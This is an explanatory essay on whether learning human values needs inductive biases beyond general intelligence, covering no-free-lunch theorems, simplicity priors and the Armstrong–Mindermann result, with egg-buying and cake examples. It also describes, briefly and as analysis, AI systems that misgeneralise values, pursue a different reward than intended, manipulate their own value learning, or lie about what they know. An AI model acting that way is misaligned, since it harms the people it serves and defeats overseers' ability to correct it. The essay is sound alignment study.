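# Does learning human values need the same inductive biases as general intelligence?

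## The question and its parts

Value learning is the attempt to get an AI system to infer from data what people value, and to act on it, instead of giving the system a hand-written rule. Like all learning, it depends on assumptions that the learner brings to the data, called inductive biases. The open question is whether the assumptions that make a system generally intelligent are also enough for it to learn human values, or whether learning values requires additional ones.

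Suppose a woman buys a box of eggs every week, and for a year she has always bought free-range eggs, which were also the cheapest in her shop. Two programs learn from her 52 receipts so that they can shop for her. One learns the rule that she buys free-range eggs, and the other learns that she buys the cheapest. Both rules fit every receipt, but when free-range eggs stop being the cheapest, the programs buy different eggs. The receipts support both rules equally, so the difference between the programs must come from something other than the receipts.

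A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one pattern over another when both fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, start from Mitchell's older definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The word "bias" is neutral here. A learner without any bias could store fifty-two weeks of receipts but could not predict week fifty-three. No-free-lunch theorems show that this dependence on bias is general, by proving that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems.

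A prior is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities, which the learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows exactly why the receipts are no help. For two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

If both hypotheses predict every purchase equally well, the last ratio is 1 and has no effect. A program that initially assigns "cheapest" nine times the probability of "free-range" will still do so after fifty-two receipts or five hundred.

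Such odds might come from a simplicity bias, a preference for hypotheses with short descriptions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks have this bias, and that a flexible learner that prefers simple solutions can handle a wide range of problems. This is about as concrete as current accounts of "the biases of general intelligence" get. In the egg example, the bias seems to favour the price rule, since comparing numbers is simpler to describe than caring about hens. But a system that already has a concept of animal welfare can state either rule in a few words, so simplicity depends partly on what the system has already learned.

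*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a version of the egg problem with more at stake. A system receives examples of happy people with high ratings and people suffering pointlessly with low ratings. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and a powerful system acting on that generalisation might build animatronic dolls. Whoever assembled the examples could easily have forgotten to include a smiling doll with a low rating. Soares still prefers learning to writing the rule by hand, for the same reason that engineers train a program to recognise cats in video instead of defining a cat.

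Soares's agent has two parts. One is a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, including people, which the agent uses to predict the outcomes of its actions. The other is a way of rating those outcomes, and the agent takes the action that leads to the best one. In machine learning, the ratings are usually given by a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions that represents what an agent wants. A shopping program could have a complete model of hens, prices and the customer, but its choice would still depend on whether the score counts uncaged hens or cents saved. Language models aren't divided into labelled parts like this, so it is much harder to say where their ratings are, or whether they have any.

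### Representing, identifying and adopting values

"Human values" is a loose term. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a usable definition: values are systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. By this definition, the shopper's box of eggs is a choice and her concern for hens is a value. Heylighen adds that most of our values are implicit, so we rely on them without being able to list them. This section leaves aside whose values should count when people disagree, because even one shopper's values are hard to work out.

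Getting her values into a system takes three jobs. A system can manage one of them and fail at the next.

Representing a value means having the concept it is about. A program that has only seen labels and prices can track the words "free-range", but it has no concept of a hen's life going well or badly. If the farm kept the label but shut the hens in the barn, the program would keep buying from it, even though the shopper would stop if she knew.

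Identifying a value means picking it out from the alternatives that fit the evidence. A program with good concepts of hen welfare and thrift still has to work out which one explains the shopper's choice. Receipts from a week with different prices would help, though more receipts at the same prices would not. Asking her would also help, provided the program can allow for people giving answers that flatter them. Soares thinks that a system with a refined enough model of humans may already hold the data it needs, for instance to deduce that people care more about whether happy-looking things have brains than about nearby breezes. The difficulty is getting the system to query its model in the right way and use the answer correctly.

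Adopting a value means acting on it, including in new situations. This does not follow from the other two jobs. Soares draws a comparison with people and natural selection. People know that evolution "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. A shopping program could likewise know exactly why the woman buys free-range eggs and still order the caged ones, because its reward function counts savings. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a complication that does not arise in learning facts. An agent that learns values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to take on new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process.

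Much of the argument about language models has come from confusing these jobs. When GPT-4 showed common sense about what people want, some observers took this as a refutation of old warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked. The 2023 forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* sketches the reply that MIRI had always worried about getting an AI to care about human values, never about getting it to understand them, though the post warns that this sketch may be unfair. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* now carries a similar note, which says that the complexity of human values bears on what one has to get a superintelligence to want. The forum post grants the point about understanding but argues that there is another job between understanding and caring. It counts identification as done only when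 people have a function they can consult about how good an outcome is, since a system that merely understands might lie or stay silent. This test is stricter than picking the right hypothesis, which a system could do without telling anyone.

Researchers also distinguish knowing from acting when they measure AI systems. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a propensity is what it tends to do, given what it can do. Representing and identifying values are mostly capabilities, while adopting them is a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists values such as benevolence, security and tradition as one family of propensities, alongside personality traits and attitudes to risk.

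Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into formulas. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steep the curve is. The probability only ever rises with θ, so more capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

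σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1. Success now requires a level between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their illustration is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle bet is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). An over-cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though either may be perfectly able to do the sum. Letting u go to infinity gives back the formula for capability. For values this means that there is a right amount to aim at, and that "more" will not find it.

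### Three possible answers

For each job, the biases of general intelligence might be enough, might help but not be enough on their own, or might favor the wrong solutions.

Heylighen comes close to the view that they suffice, at least for the early jobs. He argues that language models learn statistical patterns from text that people wrote, and absorb values along with knowledge because values are part of what makes some things relevant and others not. Someone must still make sure that the models apply these values intelligently. Soares holds the middle position. He thinks a good world model may contain the information, but someone has to design the system to extract it and act on it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues for the wrong-way answer. It draws on a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simpler, less accurate model can sometimes be preferred to a more accurate but more complex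 one. Human values are complex, so many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. This is worse than the egg problem, where the two rules fitted equally well, because here the wrong rule can be preferred even though it fits worse.

| Job | General biases suffice | They help, but something must be added | They pull the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing | Any system that predicts people well forms concepts of what they value | The concepts form, but with gaps where the data about people are thin | The system settles for a cruder concept that predicts nearly as well |
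| Identifying | With enough varied evidence, the wrong candidates drop out | Evidence narrows the field, and an assumption about which choices were mistakes has to do the rest | A short, wrong candidate wins, such as "she likes whatever is cheapest" |
| Adopting | A system that knows what people value acts on it | The knowledge is there, and training has to connect it to behaviour | Ordinary training makes the system better at pursuing something else |

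One can combine answers from different columns, for example by thinking that representation comes automatically with capability, identification needs an extra assumption, and adoption goes wrong by default. The MIRI researchers, as the forum post portrays them, hold something like this view about representation and adoption.

### Two senses of "separable"

Whether value learning is separable from capability depends on the answers and on what "separable" means. They are separable in principle if one could exist without the other, as in an intelligent agent with goals quite different from human values. They are separable in training if a developer can change one without changing the other.

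*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are separable in principle, so that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. In this sense, a brilliant agent could, without contradiction, care only about counting grains of sand.

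Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models, but even if it holds for every possible agent, it does not settle what training will produce. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Similarly, a person could logically be fluent in Latin without ever having heard of Rome, but Latin lessons do not produce such people. A training result can still support the thesis. If someone changes a capable system's goals and its abilities stay intact, then a capable agent with other goals can exist. A failed attempt would show much less, since a better method might succeed.

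The three answers have different consequences for whether values and capability can be trained separately. If general biases suffice for all three jobs, a system acquires human values as it becomes more capable, an ordinary developer could hardly leave them out, and research on value learning adds little to capability research. If the biases help but need an addition, value learning still depends on capability, because a system that cannot model people cannot model what they value. Capability does not depend on the addition, though, so a developer in a hurry can skip it. If the biases work against learning human values, values and capability are linked again, but harmfully. Each gain in capability then tends to move the system further from human values unless somebody counteracts the effect, which may reduce the gain.

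Some proposals try to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback. Reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, then trains a policy, the agent's way of choosing actions, to optimise that function. This is a sensible division of labour, but the reward function is learned too, and its learner has its own inductive biases. The same is true of the utility function in *What is ambitious value learning?*, which aims to capture what humans care about so that an AI can do better for them than they could themselves. Its proponent doesn't think learning that function is enough for safety on its own without unlimited computing power and data.

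Developers of language models also work in two stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns from a vast and varied body of data, mostly text that it learns to predict, and becomes a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, where the reward can come from human judgements of its outputs or from automatic checks of, for example, mathematics or code.

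Pretraining and post-training can each shape both a model's capabilities and its values. Text by people is full of what people value, so pretraining supplies material for values as well as for knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Sometimes a single training run can change both what a model can do and what it tends to do, so finding out whether one changed without the other requires measuring both.

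## What no-free-lunch theorems say about general learning

The three answers above all depend on general intelligence having its own biases, a single set of assumptions that works for many kinds of problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, are correct, but whether they rule this out depends heavily on what they average over. They seem to rule it out because, if no learner beats any other on average, every subject, including human values, would seem to need a learner built for it.

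### The theorem and its proof

Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) compares algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data, since a learner can get the training cases right by memorising them. Roughly, for any two algorithms, each beats the other on the same number of possible problems. This holds even for cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on data held back from training and keeping the best one. Over all possible problems, it wins only as often as "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst one.

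Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simpler version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of labels. A problem is a function f that gives each input its true label. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the rest, and its loss is the fraction of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If all functions from X to Y are equally likely, then every algorithm has the same expected loss:

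(|Y| − 1) / |Y|.

With two labels this is 1/2, and with ten it is 9/10, exactly what blind guessing achieves.

The proof is short. Fix the labels that the learner has seen, and pick one unseen input x. Suppose u inputs are unseen in total. For each label that x might have, there are |Y|^(u−1) ways to fill in the other unseen inputs, so each label of x occurs in equally many of the remaining functions. Hence

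P(f(x) = y | training labels) = 1/|Y| for every y.

Whatever method the learner uses, its guess for x is wrong with probability (|Y| − 1)/|Y|. The same holds for every other unseen input, so the average probability of error over unseen inputs is also (|Y| − 1)/|Y|.

The result holds when every wrong label counts the same, but an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995), points out that it fails for squared error. If the labels are 0 or 1 at random, a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 averages 0.5, so guessing 0.5 is better even though there is nothing to learn.

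### Four possible shoppers

The woman who buys eggs is a small example. Two bits describe each week. The first is 0 if free-range eggs are the cheapest and 1 if some other box is cheaper. The second is 0 if she shops on a weekday and 1 if she shops at the weekend. The label is 0 if she buys free-range and 1 if she buys a cheaper box. Her receipts cover the inputs 00 and 01, always with label 0. The inputs 10 and 11 are unseen, so there are four possible ways to label them.

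If the four completions are equally likely, a program that always predicts 0 is right about both unseen inputs in one completion, wrong about both in another, and right about only one input in each of the other two, so its expected error is 50%. Every other predictor has the same expected error, because its predictions also match one completion on both inputs, one on neither, and two on a single input.

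Now suppose the completions have descriptions of different lengths, and each completion has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description in bits. The lengths here are only illustrative.

| Completion | Labels on 10 and 11 | K | 2^(−K) | Weight after normalising | Error of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always free-range (all zeros) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Always the cheapest (the first bit) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1 |
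| The cheapest at weekends only | 0, 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/14 | 1/2 |
| The cheapest on weekdays only | 1, 0 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/14 | 1/2 |

The weights add up to 7/8, so dividing by 7/8 turns them into probabilities. The expected error of "always 0" is then

(4/7 × 0) + (2/7 × 1) + (1/14 × 1/2) + (1/14 × 1/2) = 5/14,

or about 36%. A program that predicts 1 both times has an expected error of 64%, and the two mixed predictors stay at 50%. There is now a best learner, although the receipts are the same as before. The whole gain comes from the prior, and it is only a gain on average. If the woman is in fact a bargain hunter, "always 0" gets every unseen case wrong.

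Making the prior unequal isn't enough by itself. Put half the probability on "always free-range", half on "always the cheapest" and none on the other two, and every predictor is back at 50%. Wolpert's later chapter makes the general point. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, holds that showing real problems to be non-uniform does not establish which algorithm to use. What counts is how well the learner matches the distribution of problems that it meets. In symbols, the probability of a cost c, given data d, is

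P(c | d) = ∫∫ P(h | d) P(f | d) M(f, h) df dh,

where h is the learner's guess, f is the true function, and M (which depends on c and d) picks out the pairs that produce that cost. P(h | d) describes the learner and P(f | d) describes the world. Wolpert calls a good match between them being "aligned", in a purely statistical sense that has nothing to do with an AI system's goals.

### The trouble with a uniform average

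Lattimore and Hutter object that a uniform distribution makes the training data worthless. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that the uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners come out equal. Wolpert argued in the 1996 paper that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify a different distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified the uniform one either, and they doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to learning problems.

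I think the critics are right, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that doesn't rely on an average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that prevents it from solving some learnable problems, though the result doesn't identify which ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms also take a model as input, which is a set of candidate hypotheses that somebody chose for the task. People then supply part of the bias for each task, and one can judge the algorithm by how well it does given that model.

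### Simplicity as a prior

The bits in the egg example stand in for a general measure. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain them all.

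Most strings, like the random digits, cannot be compressed much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings can be shortened by k bits or more. For example, at most 1 string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A uniform average over all problems is therefore almost entirely over problems with no pattern to find.

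The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, shifts the weight to the patterned ones. It gives a hypothesis h a weight of 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit in the shortest program for h halves its weight. Every hypothesis that a computer can express keeps some chance, so enough evidence can still favor a complicated hypothesis if it is true. If a universal computer runs a program made of coin flips, the probability that its output starts with x is also approximately 2^(−K(x)). Short programs come up more often because fewer flips have to come out right.

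Lattimore and Hutter prove that this prior gives a free lunch: some algorithm has an expected error below 1/2. They call the result "extremely weak", since it covers a learner that has already seen all but a fixed number of the inputs. They do better with an algorithm that always picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. If the training inputs are a random sample, its error is at most roughly

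2K(f) / m,

where K(f) is the complexity of the true function given the inputs, and m is the number of training examples. (The approximation assumes that the sample is a small part of a large, easily described set of inputs.) For a function of 500 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is about 1%.

It matters a great deal that the sample is random. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-bit inputs, with the first bit as the true label, and show the learner only the eight that start with 0. The simplest consistent rule is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If the inputs were chosen by coin flips, the learner would very likely find the right rule. The egg receipts are not a random sample, because they all come from weeks when free-range eggs were the cheapest. A simplicity bias can't make up for evidence that omits relevant cases, such as weeks when other eggs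 were cheaper.

No program can compute K exactly, so real systems can only approximate any of this.

### The choice of language

"Shortest program" also depends on the programming language. If language 2 has an interpreter for language 1 that is c bits long, then any program in language 1 also works in language 2 with the interpreter attached, so

K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c.

The constant c does not depend on x, so it hardly matters for long objects. But Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complicated, somebody could design a universal computer on which the string's complexity is 1. They dismiss such machines as unnatural, but admit that nobody has rigorously defined "natural".

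A harmless-looking change of language reverses the answer in the egg example. Suppose the label records whether she buys the cheapest box (0) or not (1), instead of whether she buys free-range. The receipts still show only zeros, but "all zeros" now means that she always buys the cheapest, and "the first bit" means that she always buys free-range. With the same description lengths as before, the price rule has a weight of 4/7, and the error of the program that always expects free-range eggs rises from 36% to 64%. Neither way of recording her purchases is obviously more natural.

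The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, which is largely true for prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the total error of a Solomonoff predictor that is proportional to the complexity of the true process, so a different language adds only a fixed amount. But as Lattimore and Hutter note, such bounds do not show when the errors will occur. A shopping program might predict correctly for five hundred weeks and make its one mistake in the first week that free-range eggs cost more. That mistake would do little harm, but a system that acts on a large scale might make its one mistake when the harm would be much greater.

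Solomonoff induction is also a disputed justification for simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) attributes the value of these predictors to their universal reliability, and questions whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, adds anything. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders cannot both use convergence to answer the worry that predictions depend on the choice of language and use approximations to answer the worry about uncomputability, because no computable approximation converges in the same way.

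This problem is worse for systems that act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the action it expects to bring the most reward. AIXI does not explore enough to correct its prior, so the bias from a bad choice of language can last indefinitely. An agent that starts out expecting disaster from a harmless action never tries it, so it never gets evidence that the action is harmless. Value learning is meant for agents, so this result bears on it more directly than the convergence theorems for pure prediction.

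Measuring complexity relative to prior knowledge makes it depend less on the choice of language. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as extra input, and Rathmanner and Hutter suggest letting y include all relevant prior knowledge. Both egg rules can then be short for a system that already has a concept of animal welfare. So we can't say whether human values are simple without specifying what the learner already knows.

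### Real problems and real networks

Goldblum and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether any of this describes actual machine learning. They tested whether real data look like draws from a uniform distribution. A trained network that predicts labels well can also compress them, because likely labels need fewer bits. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard datasets of small images, the labels took up far less space than random ones would, even after counting the size of the network and the code. They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem in which random labels are almost certainly incompressible and no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of them. The theorem does not rule out learning real labels, because those can be compressed.

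Convolutional networks are designed for images and built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues then deliberately tested them on data that breaks this assumption. They turned tables of data, including ones on airline delays and clicks, into images with one pixel per column, so that which pixels were neighbours had no meaning. The networks still predicted well, and a general preference for compressible solutions accounted for nearly all of their success.

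Language models showed a similar preference. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, close to what the Solomonoff prior would give. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. The architecture of GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured simple sequences even with random parameters, and training strengthened the preference.

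These toy formulas are far simpler than programs in general, so the match with Solomonoff is loose. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, does a bounded amount of computation per input. Some short programs need more computation than that, and a network that cannot run them may learn a shortcut that generalises badly. Simplicity for a network is therefore related to program length but not identical to it.

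*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) builds on this work and argues for soft inductive biases, meaning that a learner should allow complicated solutions but prefer simple ones. Wilson's example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line if the data lie on one, and bends only when the data require it. In his tests, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every dataset size. In a neural network, nobody writes the penalty down. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the bias as a prior over functions that is often implicit in design choices such as architecture, width and depth.

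Wilson also gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for errors scored between 0 and 1,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where h is the learned solution, n is the number of training examples, and K(h) takes the network's architecture as given. A solution that compresses to 10,000 bits, trained on a million examples, will with 95% confidence do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on its training data. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. This helps to explain how huge networks can generalise, especially as larger ones often compress to a smaller size after training. Wilson calls the reason for that an open question. It probably isn't the training algorithm alone, since he cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively.

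A general learner needs an inductive bias, and a generic one works well on many problems. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. I would keep Sterkenburg and Grünwald's weaker theorem in those debates, as a reminder that the success of a generic bias depends on the problems people have tried it on.

### Two invalid arguments about values

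No-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner needs a bias suited to its problem, but not that learning human values takes a special one. The bias that suits values could be the same one that suits grammar and airline delays. If the theorems showed that values need a special bias, they would also show that a network built for images cannot predict airline delays, yet such a network has predicted them. Values also don't look like the patternless functions that dominate a uniform average over all possible functions. People store their values in brains of limited size and apply them to situations they have never met, which nobody could do with a random table of verdicts.

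Repairing the argument would require showing something specific about values, for instance that a wrong account of them is shorter than the right one and fits the same evidence. A separate no-free-lunch result, on inferring preferences from behaviour, is an attempt to show this. It needs its own proof because it does not follow from Wolpert's theorem.

The success of a simplicity bias on images, text and tables doesn't show that a generally intelligent system will learn human values without further biases, because nobody has tested that problem. A bias can lower the average error and still fail completely on the problem one cares about. In the egg example, the prior cut the average error from 50% to 36%, but the program was still wrong every time if the woman was a bargain hunter.

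Wilson's guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the training cases. Value learning can easily break this condition, because the dangerous cases are often unfamiliar ones. The guarantee's "true error" is the error in predicting the labels, whatever they record, so if people rate a flattering answer above an honest one, a network that predicts their ratings perfectly has a true error of zero. The guarantee also covers only prediction, not whether the network adopts the values it predicts.

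This second argument would work if there were evidence that the right account of someone's values is the simplest one that fits, when expressed in the concepts the system has. For the egg buyer, "always free-range" would have to be simpler than "always the cheapest", but which rule is simpler depends on which of the two ways of labelling her receipts the system uses.

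## Why simplicity alone cannot identify what a person values

Both rules for the egg buyer, "free-range" and "cheapest", assume that she buys what she wants. But people also buy things out of habit, by mistake or against their better judgement. A system that learns values from behaviour therefore has to work out both what a person wants and how well their choices serve those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle both, even if the system has seen all of it, and argue that a simplicity bias does not solve the problem. If they are right, identifying values requires an assumption that general intelligence does not supply.

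### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes that people act optimally or make only random mistakes. A common version makes the probability of an action a in situation s proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Random mistakes then average out, but systematic ones do not. If a man who is trying to lose weight eats cake on nine evenings in ten, this model assigns eating a value ln 9, or about 2.2 units, higher than declining. Observing more such evenings only makes the estimate more certain.

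Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people are nearly rational. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The behaviour is a policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. A pair is compatible with the person if

p(R) = π.

To make the task as easy as possible, the paper then assumes that the system already knows π and the environment perfectly. The system can therefore predict what the person would do in any situation, including ones that will never arise, so it would learn nothing from observing the person further.

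Even so, every reward function fits. Take any R at all, and define a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, which completes the proof. Such a planner describes someone whose actions have nothing to do with their wants. Nobody would believe this of a friend, but nothing the friend did could refute it. In terms of probability, a learner that wants to judge R by the behaviour it would produce needs

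P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p,

and it cannot compute this without P(p), a prior over planners.

### The man who eats cake in the evening

Suppose a man turns down cake every morning and eats a slice every evening. Here are four accounts of him, each with a reward for every action and a planner.

| Account | Morning: eat | Morning: decline | Evening: eat | Evening: decline | Planner |
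|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented eater | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Dieter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward in the morning and the lower one in the evening |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Declines in the morning and eats in the evening, whatever the rewards |
| Self-saboteur | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |

All four predict that the person declines cake in the morning and eats it in the evening. The contented eater likes cake only in the evening and acts accordingly. The dieter never wants cake but resists it only in the morning. The creature of habit wants nothing and follows a routine. The self-saboteur would be better off eating cake in the morning and declining it in the evening, but always picks the worse option, getting −1 instead of 0 each time.

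Each account must include the fact that the man treats mornings and evenings differently. For the contented eater, the difference is in the rewards, and for the dieter, it is in the planner. Moving the difference between the rewards and the planner changes what the man wants but not what he does.

Suppose an assistant decides when to serve him cake and tries to maximise his reward. It will serve cake only in the evening if it models him as a contented eater, never if it models him as a dieter, and only in the morning if it models him as a self-saboteur. The table shows how much reward he loses each day, compared with the best plan for him, if the account in each column is true.

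| Assistant's plan | Contented eater | Dieter | Creature of habit | Self-saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake only in the evening | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No cake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cake only in the morning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake both times | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For example, a dieter could get 1 + 1 = 2 a day by eating no cake. If an assistant mistakes him for a contented eater, it gives him cake in the evening, and he gets only 1 + 0 = 1. If the person is a self-saboteur instead of a dieter, the same plan gives him −2 when he could have had 0.

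The column for the contented eater and the column for the self-saboteur add up to 2 in every row, so no plan can do well for both. Armstrong and Mindermann give a general version, which they take from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The regret of a policy is the reward that it gives up compared with the best policy. If V(μ, R) is the expected total reward of a policy μ under R, then

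Reg(μ, R) = max V(·, R) − V(μ, R),

and for any policy μ that an assistant might follow,

max over R of Reg(μ, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function).

An assistant that relies on behaviour alone cannot guarantee regret below half the largest possible amount. Let R be the reward function under which the largest possible regret occurs, and let −R be the same function with every sign reversed. Behaviour excludes neither. If scores are measured by R, the assistant's regret under R is the distance from the best possible score down to its own, and its regret under −R is the distance from its own score down to the worst possible one. The two regrets add up to the distance from best to worst, which is the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of it or more.

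### Why the wrong accounts are so short

Lattimore and Hutter showed that a simplicity bias is enough to escape the no-free-lunch theorem in ordinary learning. Nobody would take the self-saboteur seriously, so one might expect the same bias to discard him.

Preferring simplicity does not work here, because short but useless accounts can be constructed for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate pairs. One, illustrated by the creature of habit, combines an "indifferent" planner, which always outputs the policy π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another uses a "greedy" planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The greedy pair is quite believable for the contented eater and his cake, but it is absurd as an account of a whole life, because it counts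 every missed train and lost wallet as exactly what the person wanted. Negating both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair gives the self-saboteur.

These pairs are short for a simple reason. Let K be the length of the shortest program for an object, as before. Anyone who has a compatible pair (p, R) can get the policy with one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function. So for some small constant a,

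K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

Anyone who has the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. For the greedy pair, these lines check whether an action is the one π would choose, and search for the action with the highest reward. So for another small constant b,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so the degenerate pairs are at most a + b bits longer than the shortest pair, however complicated the person is.

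The minus signs cause a separate problem, and it affects even the correct pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The negated pair predicts the same behaviour and differs in length by only a few bits. It isn't clear which version is longer, since a program that minimises a quantity is as short as one that maximises it. A system that picked the wrong sign would predict the person's behaviour just as well, but it would work towards whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

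Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the right pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is a preference and what is a mistake, is longer than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments. They point out that the right pair contains much information about mistakes. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account has to specify the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, and under the greedy pair, for instance, nobody ever makes a mistake.

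The paper's other arguments concern how much judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study by Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. If several reasonable accounts fit the same policy, choosing between them requires extra information. The paper adds that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one, and it presents this as evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

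### Why more data does not help

Ordinary no-free-lunch theorems concern unseen cases, such as the first week in which the egg buyer faces different prices. But no unseen case can separate the four accounts of the man with the cake, because they all predict the same action in every situation. Running a planner on a reward function loses information, much as adding two numbers does. Someone who knows only that the sum is 10 can't tell whether the numbers were 3 and 7 or 4 and 6.

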